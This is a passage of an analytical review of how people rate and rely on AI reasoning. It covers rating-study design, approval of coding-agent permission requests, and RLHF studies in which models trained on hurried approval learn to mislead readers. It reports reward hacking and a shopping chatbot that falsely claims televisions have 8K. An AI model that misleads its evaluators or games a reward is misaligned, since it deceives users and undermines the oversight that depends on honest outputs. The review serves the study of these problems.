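Some researchers already do parts of this. Lim and colleagues treat understanding a trace's structure, finding its errors and trusting it as three separate things to measure. *ReTrace* (2025) asked people whether the final answer was correct, how confident they were about that, and how logically sound the reasoning was, and recorded how long they took. Someone who has just answered a question about errors will probably read the next solution more suspiciously, so it would be safer to collect all the quick verdicts first and ask the other questions in a second round.

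A study that combined the remedies could start with 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Both would have about the same length and layout, and short enough text for an average reader to finish in 30 seconds. The 320 raters would be assigned at random to four groups of 80:

| | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this reasoning look coherent?" | Group A | Group B |
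| "Is every step right? Check before you answer." | Group C | Group D |

Each rater would judge 10 correct and 10 wrong solutions, each to a different problem. The longest session would take an hour. Each group would give 1,600 verdicts, four for every solution. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least that many observations per condition in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, for example from 40 people and 40 items. Their rule is for reaction-time experiments, so it is only a rough guide here. They also warn that adding items can't always make up for having too few people, or adding people for having too few items.

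If the budget allowed more verdicts, adding raters and problems would be better than collecting more verdicts on the same solutions. Steen and Markert found that, at a fixed cost, one judgement per summary gave more reliable comparisons between systems than several.

The analysis should treat both raters and problems as samples from larger populations. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each rater and each problem its own adjustment. With x = ½ for a correct solution and −½ for a wrong one, the model for each group is

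z(probability of "trust") = −c + d′x + rater adjustment + problem adjustment.

The model should also allow for differences in d′ between raters and in how hard the mistakes are to spot between problems. It then estimates discrimination and readiness to trust separately for each group, without needing a reliable score for every individual.

If a group trusts 70% of the wrong solutions, the margin of error on that figure would be about 5 points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between two verdicts by the same rater and 0.2 between two raters' verdicts on the same solution. That is precise enough to detect effects as large as those in the three-minute comparison, and to tell whether they come from time or from the instructions.

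Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, review experiments that give a reason to expect the two to interact. People judged whether arguments were valid. Under time pressure, validity affected their answers less and the similarity between premise and conclusion affected them more, so their judgements were more like judgements of plausibility. If the same happens with longer reasoning, groups A and C should give similar verdicts, because being told to check won't make much difference in 30 seconds, and groups B and D should differ more.

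The result could also support Shen and colleagues. If group D still trusted most of the wrong solutions after three minutes and a clear instruction to check every step, that would be good evidence that such reasoning convinces people even when they inspect it carefully. If only group B became more trusting with time, the more likely explanation would be that people who don't check a fluent solution trust it more as they read more of it.

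Some of the problems could include a third solution that has the right answer but contains a false step, such as the rule that a cut and a rise of the same percentage always produce a 4% loss. If group D rejected the solutions with wrong answers but trusted this third kind, its members were probably checking the answer and not the steps.

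## Do trust ratings predict what people go on to do?

Even a well-designed rating study records only what people say about a piece of reasoning. In the studies that also measured behaviour, ratings partly predicted how readily people would follow an AI, but were much worse at predicting whether they would be right to follow it.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI's help and answered questions about how much they trusted it. Those who trusted it more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). If both measures follow bell curves, someone with above-average trust has a 64% chance of also following the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. More trusting people also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

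Some of this agreement comes from the questionnaire, which asked about people's intentions as well as their beliefs about the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same figures but calls the questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

Even a perfect correlation of this kind wouldn't show which source people turn to. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI invents facts, reasons shallowly and is weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. Although they trusted human experts more, they relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. Reliance also varies from one piece of advice to the next, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, so one overall rating can't show which advice a person will accept.

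### Bogus explanations for song-contest results

An early experiment seems to show trust and behaviour moving in opposite directions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants saw the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of the music. After guessing, they saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The simulated AI was right half the time.

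Half of the participants also saw "bogus explanations", which sounded plausible but had nothing to do with how the predictions came about. To make them, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why.

| | Predictions only | With bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 40 |
| Correct before seeing the AI | 63% | 70% |
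| Switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 people | 7 people |
| Average share of disagreements in which they switched | 8% | 8% |
| Answered the trust questionnaire | 16 people | 15 people |
| Median trust (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The numbers are too small to support Spillner and colleagues' conclusion that people with explanations followed the AI slightly less but reported more trust in it. The gap between 10 and 7 switchers is 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, and the average switching rates were identical. The researchers themselves found no statistical difference in willingness to switch.

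The comparison also uses the behaviour of 80 people but the trust scores of only 31, most of whom had ignored the AI. Of the ten people who saw only predictions and switched at least once, just one answered the trust questionnaire. Among the 15 people who saw explanations and answered it, those who reported more trust tended to switch more (Kendall's tau = 0.31). With so few people that could be chance, but it is at odds with the paper's conclusion.

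Ignoring the AI was sensible, since both groups did better than 50% without it, but this doesn't show that people recognized the explanations as flawed. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

### Rating an AI and using it

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a stronger test, which used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

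In one experiment, 183 people did a "proxy task", an artificial task that stands in for the real one. They saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would say. In the other, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people in the second experiment, 65 saw explanations, and each of them saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
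|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the similar meals, while people who made the decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

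Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand different amounts of thought. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they favoured the kind that was easier to work with. Someone making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and may take a list of ingredients as a sign that the AI is competent. Rating a reasoning trace resembles the proxy task in that it directs people to text they might otherwise have skipped.

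In the decision experiment, people did rely more on the AI with the explanations they trusted more, which were the ingredient lists. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People followed wrong recommendations 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals. Across right and wrong recommendations, they followed the AI about 74% of the time with the lists and 68% with the meals.

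The lists got higher trust ratings, but people judged the AI's recommendations less well with them. Treating each recommendation as an item to accept or reject gives a d′ of about 0.8 for the lists and 1.1 for the meals. Overall accuracy was nearly the same because the AI was usually right, so following it usually gave the right answer. A designer who chose the lists for their trust ratings would have seen no noticeable drop in total score, but would have made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

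Trust ratings and performance sometimes rise together. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 vs. 3.17) and got more questions right (74% vs. 68%). But only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and the analysis treats their many answers as independent.

### Hiring with information the AI lacks

Reading sound reasoning can also lead people to a worse decision if they know something the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 online participants, who played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. After studying ten past decisions, participants judged 40 candidates, deciding on each one before and after seeing the AI's recommendation.

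For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same two scores, each from 1 to 5, for education and experience. For the last 20, people also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Personality fit had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct answers, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

One group saw no reasoning. Another saw a paragraph giving one reason for the recommendation, and a third saw three reasons.

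| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, personality score added | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people had the extra score, visible reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about 4 points. Accuracy improved in every group, but less in the groups that saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning "crowds out" what people know.

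The agreement figures support that conclusion better than the accuracy gains do. A gain can be smaller because people finished worse or because they started better, and according to the paper, visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half. So the difference of 2 or 3 points probably doesn't come entirely from people finishing worse.

Instead of the raw trace, people also saw a version that a model had condensed into paragraphs supporting the final decision, with any sign of hesitation removed. They might have been more careful if they had seen hesitation.

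In the paper's title, "trust" means agreement with the AI. Participants answered questions about their trust in AI in general before the task, but never rated the reasoning they saw. If they had, they could have fairly rated it highly and still disagreed with the AI. For example, the AI might correctly argue that a candidate with little education and average experience resembles people the company has turned down. A manager who knows that the same candidate scored 5 for personality fit could accept every step of that argument and still have good reason to hire the candidate.

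### Do ordinary users only skim?

Shen and colleagues defended their 30-second limit by arguing that most people don't check a chatbot's answers in detail. Records of ordinary use partly support this claim, although none of the records described here include how long people spent reading.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Some of the search pages they visited had an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session on the search page in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one.

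The researchers didn't have the pages people had seen. They repeated the searches in April, when some summaries would have changed, and recorded only the first three sources. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Such errors could shift the comparison between pages with and without summaries, but they would have to be enormous for the 1% figure to be consistent with a habit of checking sources.

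A person who doesn't click may still have read the summary carefully. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, gives a median summary length of 67 words, which an average reader finishes in 17 seconds. Many searches also need no checking, because the reader recognises the answer or a wrong answer wouldn't matter.

People open few sources even when asked to judge accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) had 12 students evaluate answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. They looked at ChatGPT's the most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is tiny, but it at least rules out the explanation that the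 students opened few references because accuracy didn't matter to the task.

Checking is more visible in conversations with chatbots. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 replies to chatbot answers from two public collections. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked what supported the answer, asked whether it was right, or disputed it.

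This share leaves out people who read an answer and never replied, and it counts people as accepting the answer if they looked something up elsewhere and then continued the conversation. The conversations also come only from people who chose to share or donate them. People could rarely open a source, because only 1.3% of the answers contained a written web address, although 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority.

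Conversations also varied widely around the 28.7% average, so there is no single "realistic" reader for a rating study to imitate. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users checked or disputed the answer more than 70% of the time. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than writing help.

How people read also depends on what they are looking for. Asta, an AI research assistant, writes scientific reports in sections that open when clicked. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), readers skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in 52% of reports. Someone who goes straight to the methods may be reading more critically than someone who starts with the introduction.

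People may question a model's work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges. When Claude produced something such as a document or a program, people gave more detailed instructions, but the share of conversations in which they checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share in which they questioned its reasoning was 3.1 points lower. They may have been less critical, or they may have run the program to see whether it worked, which the conversation wouldn't show.

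### What an approval shows

Programmers who use AI agents leave a clearer record, because the agent often asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to explain why an automatic check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in making human review look weak.

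A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how much attention reviewers pay. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous command and approves the rest would approve 99.9% of commands, while one who never looks would approve 100%. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a mistake.

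To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about −1.5, which indicates an extreme bias toward approving.

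The testers may have been more careless than usual because they worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Still, 13.6% is low enough to show that routine approval can be nearly automatic.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition may have made them less attentive, or the people who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

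### Stakes, repeated use and feedback

A simple calculation shows how the stakes affect whether people act on an answer. Suppose a person thinks an answer has probability q of being right, gains G by acting on it if it is right, and loses L if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average when qG > (1 − q)L, which means when

q > L / (L + G).

At q = 80%, acting is worthwhile if the possible loss is less than four times the possible gain. A rating can at best estimate q, so to predict behaviour a researcher would also need to know the stakes and what else the person could do. None of the experiments above varied the stakes, so they can't show how well ratings given when nothing is at risk would predict decisions about medicine or money.

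*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about repeated use. Students discussed five reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for particular answers. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it argued against the student's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another.

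At the end, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback: rating (1–7) | With feedback: persuaded on the fifth | Without feedback: rating (1–7) | Without feedback: persuaded on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
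| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

With feedback, the three assistants ranked in the same order by trust rating as by students' behaviour. But it would be hard to guess from a rating of 2.5 out of 7 that people would adopt an assistant's answer 61% of the time.

One reason is that the fifth question was among those the students had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Chance alone would have produced a switching rate of about 40%. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a final question that students had answered correctly and with 95% confidence. With feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded only 21% of them, while the one that had always been right persuaded 67%. People seem to rely on an adviser they distrust when they have little else to go on.

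Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. They did think the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the others (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but this didn't affect what they did on the fifth question.

Such ratings are harder to interpret because the students rated the assistant after their last decision, when those with feedback had already learned whether that decision was right. The students may also have adjusted their opinion to match what they had done. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out a stricter test, which compares the trust people report after one problem with whether they accept the AI's answer to the next. It also notes that earlier studies found no link between reliance and people's general propensity to trust, so a personality questionnaire isn't a substitute.

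### The case for keeping ratings

In the experiment without feedback, the students' willingness to follow the assistant showed no systematic change over five conversations. So if people never find out whether an answer was right, their first reaction to an assistant may remain a fair guide to how they treat it later. This probably applies to most readers of search summaries, because they rarely open the sources that would let them check the answer.

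First experiences can also affect whether people come back. Among first-time users of Asta, 10% of those who ran into an error returned, compared with 53% of those whose first use succeeded. The errors were apparently breakdowns of the tool rather than flaws in its reasoning, and nobody collected ratings, so this is only indirect evidence that trust ratings predict whether people return. Still, a company that wants people to adopt a product has good reason to ask what they think of it in the first minute.

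Ratings are also cheap, though they can save less than expected. Buçinca and colleagues paid people $2 for the proxy task, which took 7 minutes on average, and $5 for the real decisions, which took 10. Most of the extra cost of measuring behaviour probably comes from building a realistic task with known answers. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, not replace them. Asking for a trust rating every few questions during a decision task adds only seconds.

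A quick rating is most useful when the rating task resembles the situation a researcher wants to predict. Thirty seconds is plenty of time to read a 67-word search summary, and "Would you act on this without looking further?" is close to the choice a real reader makes. A 30-second rating of a long mathematical solution, or of a plan that an agent is about to carry out, would bear little resemblance to what many users do, such as asking questions, rejecting the plan or running the code.

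## What happens when models are trained on hurried approval?

AI developers use people's ratings to train models as well as to test them. If raters regularly approve of a certain kind of mistake, training can make the model produce more of it.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. The developers then gradually adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. They want correct answers, but this training directly rewards only predicted human approval.

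Some algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a share a of the model's answers is correct, and H and F are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that readers accept. Then

approval = aH + (1 − a)F.

The trusting readers in the earlier invented example accept 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, they approve 80% of its answers. Raising its accuracy to 60% increases approval to only 82%. Keeping accuracy at 50% but making wrong answers convincing enough that readers accept 80% of them increases approval to 85%. If readers couldn't tell right from wrong at all, H would equal F and extra accuracy would not increase approval. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

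### Three minutes for a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real readers. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,750 words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Then 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but an average reader would need about 16 minutes to read it.

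In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

The readers had good reason to try, since each verdict on a question paid $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. Wen and colleagues had also hired 45 people for this task and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who did very badly, especially if they agreed with everything the model wrote.

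These readers judged the models before and after training, but they didn't supply the training scores. One reward model for the questions imitated the judgments of people who had worked without a time limit. A more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running a few.

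| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Readers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the specialised reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

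Did training make readers more lenient in general, or worse at telling right from wrong? The figures allow a rough answer. The error rate is a(1 − H) + (1 − a)F, and subtracting it from the approval rate gives

approval − error rate = a(2H − 1).

If the model's accuracy a stays the same, this difference can change only if H does. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so readers accepted about as many correct programs as before. If half of the answers to the questions were correct, acceptance of correct answers rose by about 2 points with the general reward model and fell by about 10 with the specialised one. Readers therefore accepted many more wrong answers without accepting many more right ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

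The size of the change is uncertain. The false acceptance rates come from items that the model got wrong both before and after training, apparently about 100 per column. If each output got one verdict, the margin of error on each rise is about 13 points. But a few gullible readers can't explain the results, since the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of readers in the three columns. Readers also didn't stop trying. They used the full three minutes per question both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

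The programmers' stated confidence is less informative because of how the study paid them. A verdict given with 100% confidence paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong. A programmer with probability q of being right could expect 1 + 8q dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2q for claiming 75%, so claiming certainty paid more on average whenever q was above one in six. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage answers of "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities.

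When they trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval, correctness increased and false acceptance rose much less. Readers found these models' explanations for the questions less convincing and often chose "unsure". These results suggest that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Missing stories

How realistic were those flaws? Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and found that much of the information was missing during training. They had planned to build on the work, but when they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of their answers.

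The code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it labeled about 86–88% of the examples as insufficient. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score about 56% or 57%. Partial clues could raise that a little, but accuracy started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve.

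The reward model had an even bigger disadvantage because it wasn't given the story. It could judge whether an argument sounded good but couldn't check it against the text. In the formula, such a judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so a model gains almost nothing by being right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

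This is strong evidence that the original training gave the model little chance to improve. But it covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. The improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong. Its wrong answers could have become more convincing to hurried readers even as its accuracy rose, and nobody has tested whether they did.

One of their checks also complicates their explanation. When they put the cuts back but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected. But it no longer fell while the reward rose, which is how they define reward hacking. If the missing information had been entirely responsible for the reward hacking, as they conclude elsewhere, restoring the cuts should have brought it back. The change of model or prompts must have mattered too. Wen and colleagues' argument holds if approval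 rises without a matching rise in accuracy, even if accuracy doesn't fall, and a reward that climbs while accuracy stays near chance seems to fit that description.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately to imitate flawed supervision, since real people can't check a long article in a few minutes. They hadn't told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They added that cutting long texts is common, especially for developers with less computing power than the leading companies.

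I find this reply only partly convincing. Hurried readers miss most of a long story, but they can look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't. The reply also gives no good reason to hide most of the story from the model that answers. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list what the reward model received, and the story isn't on the list, but the main text presents the whole procedure as common practice.

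The finding about readers holds despite the critique. Readers had the stories and the same time limit throughout, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. A developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. For the story questions, however, this evidence does not support the claim that ordinary RLHF causes the effect, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

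The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues made only small exploratory checks of this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, only ten programmers served as readers, and the rise in the error rate only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

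The two sides agree on the general risk. Chandna and colleagues say it is "clearly true" that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgements of paid raters. The models were also small and old, with about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

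### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

Training only for correct answers avoids rewarding persuasion, but it can produce reasoning that people can't follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with primary-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). As training went on, the model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

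To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds per solution, enough for an average reader to read about 180 words, including the question. Readers had to judge the whole solution, not just the answer, without a calculator or scratch paper, and to guess if time ran out. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

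Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so accepting every solution would have scored 50%. Readers could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions the model wrote before it was trained for correctness alone. After that training, they were noticeably slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried training a model to write solutions that are easy to check, adapting a 2021 proposal by other researchers. They rewarded the model for correct solutions that a much smaller model could recognise as correct. The smaller model stood in for a person with limited ability, and they hoped that solutions it could check would also be easier for people to check.

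The results supported this. Over successive rounds of training, readers judged the solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions. The model had also become much better at mathematics. No person had taken part in the training, so the model hadn't been directly rewarded for making its solutions easier for people to judge.

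The main experiment was better designed than an earlier pilot. In the pilot, ten people judged solutions over a month, in order from the earliest round of training to the latest, so any change in their accuracy could have come from practice or tiredness. The main experiment assigned solutions to readers at random and limited each person to four hours of work. But it covered only one set of fairly easy problems, and excluded those for which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong.

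### The legibility tax

The model trained for checkability got fewer problems right than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the first model and 80% for the second.

Whether that is worth paying depends on the readers. Suppose they can't tell right from wrong at all in the 80% model's solutions. The ones they accept are then right 80% of the time. For the 60% model to match this, we need

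0.6H / (0.6H + 0.4F) = 0.8,

which gives H/F ≈ 2.7. Readers would have to accept its correct solutions 2.7 times as often as its wrong ones. The trusting readers in the invented example manage a ratio of only 1.3, and the wary ones 1.9. If readers accepted 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, 93% of what they accepted would be right. The tax would then be a good bargain wherever a mistake costs much more than having to throw a solution away.

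Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and having another write up the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answer, into a form that a smaller model could check.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
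| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the older method probably overstates the new one's advantage. A drop from 57% to 22% is much larger than the original tax, and Kim and Lee note that their version of the older method didn't let the model reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of the drop.

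They also didn't test the translations on people. They observed that the text generally became shorter and better structured, but readers can prefer such text without getting better at judging whether it's correct. Testing this matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time and the translator keeps nearly all of its answers, so readers need translations that make the mistakes easier to find.

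Separating solving from translating also means that the translation is written after the solver has finished, so it may be easy to check but unfaithful to the solver's reasoning. That hardly matters when the task is to find the price of a coat, but it would matter to someone reading the trace for signs of reward hacking.

It isn't clear how general the tax is. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 models and tested whether weaker models could finish the problems when given partial traces. They report that traces from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39).

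Their ranking of the models is more mixed than that suggests. The most accurate model came 11th for helpfulness, but the third most accurate came first and the fourth came third. We calculate from the published ranks that the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with just 12 models. The readers were small language models, and a trace that helps one of them continue a calculation may not help a person find a mistake in it.

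### Rating the advice after the outcome

Another approach is to change when people give their ratings instead of changing the reasoning. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. Someone who has just received shopping advice rates it by how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot's words have shaped that expectation.

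In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did. A customer who believes this may rate the chatbot highly and buy one of those two. After unpacking it, the customer would presumably have preferred a chatbot that admitted none was suitable.

Liang and colleagues scored the outcome separately from the rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

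Researchers trained chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, using a large language model to simulate the customer and give the ratings. When the simulated customer rated the shopping chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the outcome score fell below zero. When it rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase had turned out, both rose.

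Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice could be unethical, so the method has a model simulate the outcome and shows the rater the result. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it can run without access to what the chatbot told the customer. When it does, the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the outcome sound better than it is.

Real people took part only after the training, in an online study that recorded the quality of their choices, their satisfaction and how often they regretted a choice. Liang and colleagues report that training with hindsight improved both the participants' outcomes and their satisfaction. This matters because simulated customers and real people might be fooled in different ways. The result also suggests that a company can give useful advice and keep its customers happy, at least when the customers find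 out what they bought.

Judging in hindsight is easier for raters than checking carefully. They can see that the television lacks 8K without the extra time or expertise they would need to find the flaw in an argument. The method works best when the outcome is this clear. It would be much harder to apply to a moral verdict, or to advice whose effects take years to appear.

It also rewards good outcomes rather than sound reasoning steps. The false 4% rule gives the right price for the coat, so a shopkeeper who used it would still rate it highly after checking the till.
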